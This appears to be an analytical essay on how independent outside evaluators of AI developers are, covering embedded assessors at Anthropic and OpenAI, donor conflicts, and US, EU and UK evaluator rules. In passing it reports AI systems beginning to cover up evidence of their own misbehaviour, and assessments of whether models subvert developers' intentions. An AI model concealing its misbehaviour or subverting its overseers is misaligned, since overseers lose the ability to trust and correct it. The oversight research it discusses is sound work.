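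Arthur Andersen audited Enron and also sold it consultancy, which gave Andersen a reason to keep Enron happy. Accenture has a similar reason to keep Anthropic happy. It also has an incentive that Andersen lacked, because it earns money by helping its own clients use Claude. A damaging report about Claude could cost Accenture sales even if Anthropic didn't object to it.

Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic one, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Faculty had also done safety assessments with the UK's AI Security Institute and employed more than 400 people when Accenture agreed to buy it, as AI Spectrum India's *Accenture to acquire Faculty to scale AI capabilities* reported. Few non-profits could supply evaluators on that scale. But the OpenAI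 partnership protects Accenture's judgement only when a finding is bad for Anthropic and neutral or good for its rivals. If Faculty found that a safeguard every developer relies on doesn't work, Accenture would risk losing business with all of them.

Accenture's access also came more slowly than the September announcement suggested. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in mid-October Anthropic described its partnerships other than the one with METR as at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture's agreement is not exclusive, so Anthropic was free to give another evaluator more access.

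### Anthropic and METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Under the plan announced in September, METR would use its own funds.

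Anthropic's staff can talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. Those details could matter to a safety assessment, since a model's design affects how easily anyone can monitor it, and they are also among Anthropic's most valuable secrets.

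METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then tell readers whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing what was removed. These terms are better than those Anthropic apparently wanted at first. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks later told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open.

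Anthropic grants three levels of access:

- Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish them. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at this level.
- Those at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute.
- The third level adds access close to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator that has it.

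The level affects how much a reader can conclude from a favourable review. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR published a review of the same report's misalignment section on 20 October. If both reviews were favourable, METR's would be better evidence, because Anthropic could have stopped SecureBio from publishing an unfavourable one. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

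Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, who works for the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that large banks get rotating teams of examiners with decades of established practice, while six people at an AI company would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents and would leave some things unreviewed. He would still rather have the scheme than not. Another difference is that a regulator sends examiners whether or not the bank wants them, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

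### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November and linked it to its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and leading AI companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, describe what each assessor will do.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can make them do it, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
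- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within that run. The two sides had still to agree the scope of a second assessment, of the systems that monitor models.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Both intend a follow-up of about eight weeks, with broader access, in early 2027.
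- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models to find and correct faults during training. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, though it will also publish some of them.

OpenAI will give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). This is much more than outside evaluators normally get. Critics objected mainly that it fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

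Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can report this if the logs show the gap. If Apollo has no access to those logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the gap, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said about the monitoring system.

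Some of this is reasonable, because an engineer may be mistaken and a company shouldn't have to see every casual remark in print. Apollo's terms also rule out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The weakness is that OpenAI chooses the witnesses and controls one of the two ways to confirm what they say.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, argued that OpenAI would not have the final say on so much of a truly independent investigation. The limited scope may be a bigger problem than the limited access. Mowshowitz observed that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though Anthropic had presented such checks as a main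 purpose of embedded evaluation.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Other ties | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Joint business group; Accenture's clients use Claude | Like an employee's in the September plan; more limited in October | More limited rights than METR's |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Free use of models | Six people, close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can criticise |
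| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | Selected models and data; approved staff | Two reports, with redactions; staff statements need confirmation |
| METR at OpenAI | METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies | Free use of models | Records and checkpoints from one training run | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | Selected models, tests and documents | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
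| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Reported takeover interest from OpenAI | Internal models during training | Goodfire will publish some findings |

The restriction on Transluce is serious because the public has few other ways to learn about models used only inside the company. Goodfire's position is different from that of the other three. Zvi Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that refuses such an offer is not desperate to please OpenAI, but its owners would still know that OpenAI might one day make them rich, a tie of the same kind as the hope of a future job. Mowshowitz thought the work looked much like contract work for OpenAI, and he has a point, since Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models.

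### The dismissed researchers

Rules on who may talk to assessors matter more at OpenAI because it had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

The three researchers objected to the November scheme because they thought it retreated from Altman's promise and would make it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week at OpenAI, he watched outside auditors negotiate with the company for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He wrote that nobody had a good answer.

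OpenAI's reason for the dismissals concerns what the researchers did with information, while the researchers' published criticism concerns the terms for assessors. Either side could be right about its own subject, and outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. A company that holds dangerous and valuable secrets needs to enforce confidentiality, and the researchers have an obvious interest in how people see their departure.

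Whoever was right, an engineer thinking of telling an assessor about a problem may now be afraid to, knowing that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outsiders. Some of Boeing's certification staff were also afraid to speak up, even though they had a legal role in the process. OpenAI could reduce this fear by stating in writing what staff may tell an assessor and protecting anyone who stays within those limits.

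### METR's donors

METR is the hardest of these evaluators to classify. It doesn't sell consultancy to developers and says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

METR relies on donations. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. Some of the money comes through pooled funds, which combine gifts from several donors, so readers can't identify the original donors from the fund's name.

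In September the writer Kevin Bass accused METR of having a hidden financial conflict of interest, in a post on X that drew nearly five million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the accusation without assessing whether it was true. Bass's argument relies on a series of connections starting with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and some are stronger than others.

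- Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares. He has confirmed this, adding that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. Forbes had reported that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025.
- The shares help to pay for the couple's two grant-making bodies, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. The latest available tax filing by Good Ventures shows $10.1 billion in assets but groups its private investments under general headings, so it doesn't mention Anthropic by name.
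- The two bodies support METR. This is Bass's claim, and the tax filing as Protos describes it does not establish it.
- METR treats Anthropic leniently as a result. Bass calls its safety reviews curiously positive, which is an opinion about the reviews and doesn't show what caused them.

The sums are large enough to take the charge seriously. Forbes put the donated holding at no more than 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. If an unfavourable report cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, a holding of that size would lose about $770 million, more than ten times the $71 million in new commitments that METR had announced over the previous six months. A donor who cared only about the foundation's value would have a reason to dislike such a report.

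The donor's shares could affect METR's findings, however, only if the donor put them ahead of the work it was paying for, and METR knew or guessed this and depended on the donor too much to risk displeasing it. Nobody has produced evidence of either. METR says in its conflict policy that it tries to have broad and independent funders. It could most easily settle the question by publishing each large donor's share of its income, including the original donors behind pooled funds, and any significant holdings those donors have in AI developers. The objection would be much weaker if Moskovitz's foundation supplied 2 per cent of METR's income. At 40 per cent there would be a real conflict, though a more remote one than Accenture's.

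### Free access

METR also accepts access and free tokens from AI companies. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes, and developers normally charge customers by the token. METR uses the free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. It says it has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company.

METR could presumably ask its donors to pay for the tokens, but it has no substitute for access to unreleased models and internal records, which only the developer has. METR can replace a donor who withdraws, but it would lose its best access to a frontier developer if Anthropic ended the arrangement. The same is true of Apollo, Transluce and every other evaluator in this position, so this is a weakness of voluntary access more than of METR.

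METR's recent conduct gives some reason to think it will risk annoying developers. Its staff investigated the Hugging Face attack, and its president, Chris Painter, submitted testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about that incident and patterns in AI agent risks across the industry. A week later, METR warned that AI systems were beginning to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. Despite this criticism, METR kept at least some access to OpenAI, which signed a new agreement with it in November. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive".

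### Shared beliefs and friendships

Some critics are more concerned about METR's social ties than its finances. Moskovitz describes himself as an effective altruist, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and devotes much of its attention to catastrophic risks from AI. Protos lists effective-altruist non-profits among the links between Anthropic and METR. It also quotes a commenter who pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister.

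A shared outlook may bias evaluators, and no declaration of income would reveal it. Evaluators and developers from the same community may have the same worries and blind spots, and may trust each other's explanations too readily. ICNIRP faces a similar complaint, that its field is small and the people in it agree on the main question. The reply in both cases is that the people who first took the subject seriously also know the most about it.

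Bass alleged both that stories of AI "doom" raise the value of Anthropic's shares and that METR's reviews of Anthropic are too kind. These accusations are in tension, because people who believe AI could be catastrophic should be inclined to report too many hazards, which would make a clean report from them especially reassuring. The two accusations are consistent only if METR thinks that AI in general is dangerous and that Anthropic is the company developing it responsibly.

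Researchers could test whether METR favours Anthropic by comparing how it treats similar faults at Anthropic and at OpenAI. They would have to allow for METR's broader access to Anthropic. METR can look across much of Anthropic but at only one training run at OpenAI, so it could easily find more problems at Anthropic even if it favoured the company.

A wider range of evaluators would help more than excluding people for their beliefs. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Accenture is useful here because its consultants are unlikely to share METR's assumptions. Its conflict is commercial, while METR's possible bias is intellectual, so a finding they agreed on would be better evidence than the same finding from two organisations like METR. This would work only if Accenture had enough access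 and was free to publish a disagreement.

### What "meaningfully independent" requires

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter that called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of the technology. They set three minimum conditions:

- No frontier AI company owns the evaluator or has a role in governing it.
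- The evaluator does no other substantial business with such companies.
- Its pay, and any other reward it gets, does not depend on what it finds.

Accenture meets the first condition and clearly fails the second. Anthropic's fee does not in itself breach the third, because the letter prohibits only payment that depends on the result. METR meets all three by its own account. The minimum conditions do not mention donors, so METR would still meet them if everything Bass claimed about its funding were true.

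The phrase "or other reward" could later become a problem for METR. Continued access is valuable, so if a developer renewed it only for evaluators whose reports it liked, access would become a reward that depends on the findings. Whether METR meets the third condition in practice therefore depends partly on Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer could remove the doubt by committing to a fixed term of access that it can't cut short because of a report.

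Apollo and Transluce appear to meet the first condition, but whether they meet the other two depends on who pays them and on what terms. Goodfire is still owned independently of OpenAI, but it would have trouble meeting the second condition if OpenAI pays for Goodfire's platform as well as for the assessment.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, also proposed minimum operating conditions in 2025. These cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the strongest of the six on access. Recusal applies to individuals, whom the letter's three conditions don't cover. A METR employee who owns Anthropic shares or is married to someone on its staff would have a personal conflict even if METR had none. To check for such conflicts, outsiders would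 need a declaration of interest from each team member, like those ICNIRP publishes.

METR went further on 14 October, proposing that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI meets much of the proposal on openness but not the one on private interviews, because OpenAI must approve an employee before Apollo can have a substantive private conversation with them.

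The next day Anthropic published its own requirements for evaluators of frontier models: expertise, economic and operational independence from the developer, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, an independent evaluator should not, for example, hold shares in the developer or receive funding from it. Accenture, which Anthropic had chosen four weeks earlier and was paying directly, does not meet that standard of independence.

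## How are governments designating AI evaluators, and what do they require of them?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own outside evaluators without needing government approval. In 2026 California, Connecticut and Illinois passed laws on who may check AI developers, and members of Congress introduced a federal bill. Several of these measures rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems or developers against set criteria. The table compares the American measures with the European Union's AI Act.

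| Measure and status | Who admits or appoints evaluators, and how many | What independence means | Who pays | Must developers use one? | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, law since September 2026 | A state agency designates IVOs; no limit | No dependence on the developer for operations or management; pay can't depend on results | The developer may, at market rates | No | Criteria for designation, but no duty to publish assessments |
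| California AB 1405, law since September 2026 | Auditors register with the same agency; no limit | No interest or relationship likely to impair independence | Unclear | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Details of registered auditors |
| Illinois SB 315, law since July 2026 | The developer picks an auditor | Neither has a financial interest in the other; pay can't depend on results | The developer | Yes, yearly from 2028, if it is large | A summary and a redacted report |
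| Connecticut pilot, passed in 2026 | A state department approves up to five bodies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | An outside evaluation of the pilot |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House | A federal official licenses IVOs | Unclear | Probably the developer | Yes, for the largest | Developers' own reports on their models |
| EU AI Act, in force | The European Commission appoints a panel of up to 60 experts and can appoint others | Independence from every AI provider | The Commission | Yes, if the Commission orders an evaluation | Experts' declarations of interest |

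The American measures mostly settle which evaluators are eligible and leave the developer to hire one. The EU's official evaluators work for the Commission.

### California's two laws

The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether a body can assess the risks of an AI system, employs enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of the developer's control. A developer may pay an IVO "at reasonable market rates" if neither the payment nor its size depends on the result.

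These criteria are looser than the conditions in the AI researchers' letter of 18 September, which also ruled out other substantial business with frontier AI companies. SB 813 addresses such business only with a general instruction that financial relationships should not affect an IVO's judgement. Accenture could therefore qualify to assess Anthropic unless the agency writes a stricter rule. The agency will also have to decide whether free computing counts as a financial relationship. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, supplied by OpenAI, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

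Developers don't have to hire an IVO, so designation alone won't bring it customers. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary in its announcement of the law. An early version of the bill would have made certification much more valuable to developers. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

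Without the presumption, developers have less reason to hire any verifier, but also less reason to seek a lenient one. A high credit rating was worth buying partly because the law attached benefits to it. The narrower bill was also easier to pass. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records seven votes against it in the state Senate in January, when it would still have created a new state commission, and none in August.

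Developers will have some influence over the criteria, because the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and "engineers from AI companies that are competitors". Rivals may stop each other from writing a rule that favours one company, but they are less likely to object to one that eases the burden on all of them. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, the non-profit that Freedman runs, as the source of the bill, so Fathom's support isn't evidence from a neutral party.

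AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, a weaker form of recognition than designation. Auditors join by paying a fee and supplying information, so registration doesn't show that the state has judged their work. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

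AB 1405 also bars a registered auditor from seeking or negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The digest of the final law retains only the ban during the audit and a general rule against relationships likely to impair independence. An auditor could apparently submit a favourable report and apply for a job with the company the next day. Sarbanes-Oxley is stricter for financial auditors. If one takes certain senior jobs at a company they audited, their old firm can't audit that company for a year.

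Citizen Portal reported that, at a hearing on an earlier version of the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed it as premature because there were no settled standards for AI audits. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, compared registered AI auditors with the accountants who check companies' finances. The Chamber had a point, since a registered auditor can choose an easy standard if none has been agreed. But the public can at least use a register to see who did the work, and the state can punish an auditor who lies even before a standard is finished.

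### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this duty to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. From January 2028, these developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

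Most of what the auditor checks comes from the developer. Under the act, a large developer has to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how the company handles catastrophic risks and sets the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. The act defines catastrophic risks as foreseeable risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. If a developer set its threshold for help with biological weapons far too high, an honest auditor could confirm that every model stayed below it and that the company had followed its framework, even if one of the models was dangerous. TÜV Rheinland's audits of PIP's quality system had a similar gap, because they did not establish what was in the implants.

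A compliance audit is still useful, because developers sometimes break their promises and because the auditor must also assess in detail whether the company's internal controls work and whether the senior people in charge have enough power. A conflict of interest should do less damage in such an audit, since checking a written commitment leaves less room for judgement than deciding how dangerous a model is.

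The act prohibits a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, but its list of definitions doesn't include the phrase. A narrow reading would cover shares and perhaps loans, so Accenture could audit Anthropic despite their joint business group. A broad reading would cover any contract that makes one company's income depend on the other's success, which would exclude Accenture and might exclude many other consultancies. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, the act doesn't separately ban auditors from selling other services to a developer, so its limits on commercial ties depend largely on how "financial interest" is interpreted.

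Its rules on individuals are better. The audit report must name everyone who worked on it and disclose any conflicts of interest they have, along with the firm's procedures for managing conflicts. A reader could learn, for example, that an auditor was married to one of the developer's employees.

Under Illinois law, the developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, but it can first remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The Attorney General also receives a redacted copy. The auditing provisions don't give auditors a right to object publicly to redactions, and they let the developer impose confidentiality rules on the auditor. METR has a right to object publicly under its voluntary agreement with Anthropic, which gives it more freedom to speak than Illinois guarantees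 to auditors in compulsory audits.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine would be 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that must be audited. Bad publicity from an audit may worry a developer more than the fine, provided the important findings are not redacted.

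Developers also had some say in the act. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets responded to concerns from Anthropic, among others. Consulting Anthropic made sense because it knows what an auditor would need to see, but it also has an interest in who qualifies. One legislator, Didech, expected both small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms to do the work. The accounting firms have auditing experience, but many also sell consultancy, and AI developers are attractive clients.

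### Connecticut and Congress

Connecticut is testing verification in a small pilot. The Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five outside bodies to verify compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). A university-based policy institute will evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. This is a sensible way to learn whether verifiers find anything, though five bodies and a few volunteers may not give the institute much to measure.

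The enacted law, Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), sets up a working group on AI and reserves six of its 16 voting seats for representatives of industries that develop or use AI. Under another provision, carried over from older law, a financial interest in a company "shall not constitute a conflict of interest" for a member of a committee on technology jobs and training who follows the state's ethics code. By Thompson's definition, that member would still have a conflict. Neither group evaluates AI models, so the rule does less harm than it would if it applied to a body that judged their safety.

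The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is more ambitious. Six House members, three from each party, introduced it on 23 July. The House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and it had gone no further by early September. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in January 2027.

Under the bill, as BillTrack50 describes it, large developers would undergo a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Licensed IVOs would continuously assess the very largest developers and judge whether their frameworks are good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising so far because it doesn't write technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date.

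A verifier that judged whether a framework is adequate could object to a threshold set too high, which would close the gap in the Illinois audit. It would also have much more discretion, which would make a commercial tie more dangerous. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), an Under Secretary would license and oversee the IVOs. Cybersecurity Dive reported instead that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would certify them and receive their audits. Each violation of the bill's reporting rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

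### The European Union

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission, the EU's executive, choose who evaluates a model. The Commission appoints a scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and must publicly declare their interests. The panel can alert the Commission's AI Office to a model that may pose large-scale risks. The AI Office can then evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts, who must meet the same independence requirement.

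The Commission can also demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The fine can be up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No outside evaluator in the United States or Britain has the backing of such a penalty when it asks a developer for access.

The strict independence test will probably exclude some of the people who know frontier models best, since many have worked for or advise developers. The Commission can offset this loss more easily than most bodies because it can compel developers to explain their systems rather than rely on their former employees to do it.

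Official evaluations are likely to be rare, however. For routine testing, the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. Developers choose these evaluators, and can do without them if they search and find nobody qualified, or if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. Most European evaluations could therefore resemble the American ones, although a developer that hires a weak evaluator risks having its model tested again by a stronger one.

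### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, the accord describes four layers of protection. A company monitors its models through internal controls, an internal team checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator tests whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

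The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no agency to supervise compliance. It doesn't define independence, set qualifications for auditors or require them to publish anything. A company could satisfy it by using either METR, which takes no money from developers, or a consultancy that earns most of its income from the company it assesses. The accord leaves so much open that OpenAI could link its November assessments to it while giving its four assessors very different terms.

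The lack of detail is understandable because the companies and the White House could agree on one page quickly, while agreeing on a definition of independence might have taken months and excluded evaluators already at work. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and acknowledged that governments may later turn the agreement's steps into law. The structure resembles one used in finance, where a board committee receives reports from internal and external auditors.

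Some of those who object most to the missing definition sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the examples of an evaluator that helped design the controls it later examines and one that agrees to leave the main risks out of its work. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as *Fortune* disclosed above her article. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor acknowledges that a credible market would benefit careful auditors commercially by protecting them from cheaper rivals who do the work badly.

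Anyone can confirm their criticism by reading the page, so their interest is a better reason to examine their remedy than to doubt the criticism. If the signatories required accreditation, established audit firms would have an advantage over small research groups that may understand AI models better. The SEC created a similar problem when it recognised only rating agencies that already had a national following. Desai herself accepts that auditors and technical evaluators have different skills and that neither background automatically qualifies someone for the whole job.

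### The American testing centre

The United States also has a government body that tests AI models, the closest the country has come to a single designated evaluator. The Biden administration created it within the Commerce Department as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and it recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Developers give it access voluntarily, and it can't stop them from releasing a model.

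Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives the center's budget as $10 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, or 20 times the center's budget. With $10 million, the center could test a few models well but would struggle to keep up with every important release.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired a director who had worked at Anthropic and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also the centre's acting director.

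There are reasonable grounds for not appointing someone from a developer. EFSA, the European food regulator, bars experts from its panels for two years after they leave an industry job, and a rival of Anthropic might have doubted that the director would treat it fairly. But EFSA publishes its rule and applies it before it appoints anyone, whereas a dismissal days after the appointment looks more like a change of mind. Trump had also put two technology investors, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, in charge of AI policy. The administration could defend treating them differently because making policy is a different job from testing models, but it would need to explain this. Staff may become cautious about what they report if they believe a director can lose the job over a past employer or for displeasing someone in the White House.

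The centre then stopped publishing its assessments of how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress asked why. OpenAI, which the centre tests, had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A single federal evaluator could be more convenient for OpenAI than separate rules in every state, and better testing could help it avoid accidents.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Defenders of the arrangement think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have some grounds, since few people in Washington would miss a small Commerce Department office, and a president who sees the centre's results can act on them quickly. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, but pointed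 to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a report on risks he has commissioned from his science advisers, and his aim of continued American leadership.

Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects that the administration is treating model safety as a matter of national security, which encourages secrecy and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights aside. His argument against secrecy is a good one when applied to a test's overall conclusions. Some details, such as a working method of attack, do need protection, but the centre could withhold those and still say which models it had tested and whether it found serious problems. The Associated Press offers a comparison with the road-safety agency NHTSA, which crashes cars into walls and shares the data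 with the public.

Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. The former officials spoke anonymously, and their account is about who reports to whom. A lack of staff could also partly explain why the centre stopped publishing. Whatever the cause, the halt matters because outsiders can no longer compare the centre's conclusions with anyone else's.

Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, also questions what government testing is for if the administration encourages developers to hire their own evaluators. The accord doesn't give the centre a role, so the country's official evaluator has the least public information to offer just as developers are opening up to evaluators they choose.

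### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain also put its evaluator inside a government department, but gave it much more money. It set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to the Associated Press, the institute's budget is about eight times the American centre's, which would make it about $80 million a year.

The money helped the institute recruit from developers. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. Former employees know where a company's tests are likely to be weak, but they may still have friends and shares there. Although the institute takes no fees from developers, some of its staff may also expect to work for one again. That expectation is harder to deal with, because government salaries rarely match developers'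 and few other employers need the same skills.

The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. It relies on developers agreeing to let it test some models before release, and this reliance can affect what the public learns. In May 2024 it published results for five models under colour names, so readers could see that a model had given expert-level answers about chemistry but not which company had made it. Later that year it and the American centre jointly published named results for one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The named results were far more useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on a particular model.

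The institute has also said that it isn't a regulator and doesn't certify any system as safe. That accurately reflects what its tests can establish, but it gives the institute less power over companies than the FDA or the FAA, whose approval a company needs before it can sell its product.

The institute is not entirely separate from private evaluators. It is one of METR's supporters, and it has done safety work with Faculty, which is now part of Accenture. If the institute, METR and Accenture all cleared a model, their assessments would not be entirely independent.

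### What public money cures, and what it adds

A developer can't cut the fee of a tax-funded evaluator or switch to a more lenient competitor, and the evaluator's staff don't lose a bonus if Claude sells badly. These are advantages over Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic, and they don't depend on anyone's good character. Public money can also pay for work that no customer would order, such as testing for a hazard that every developer would prefer to ignore.

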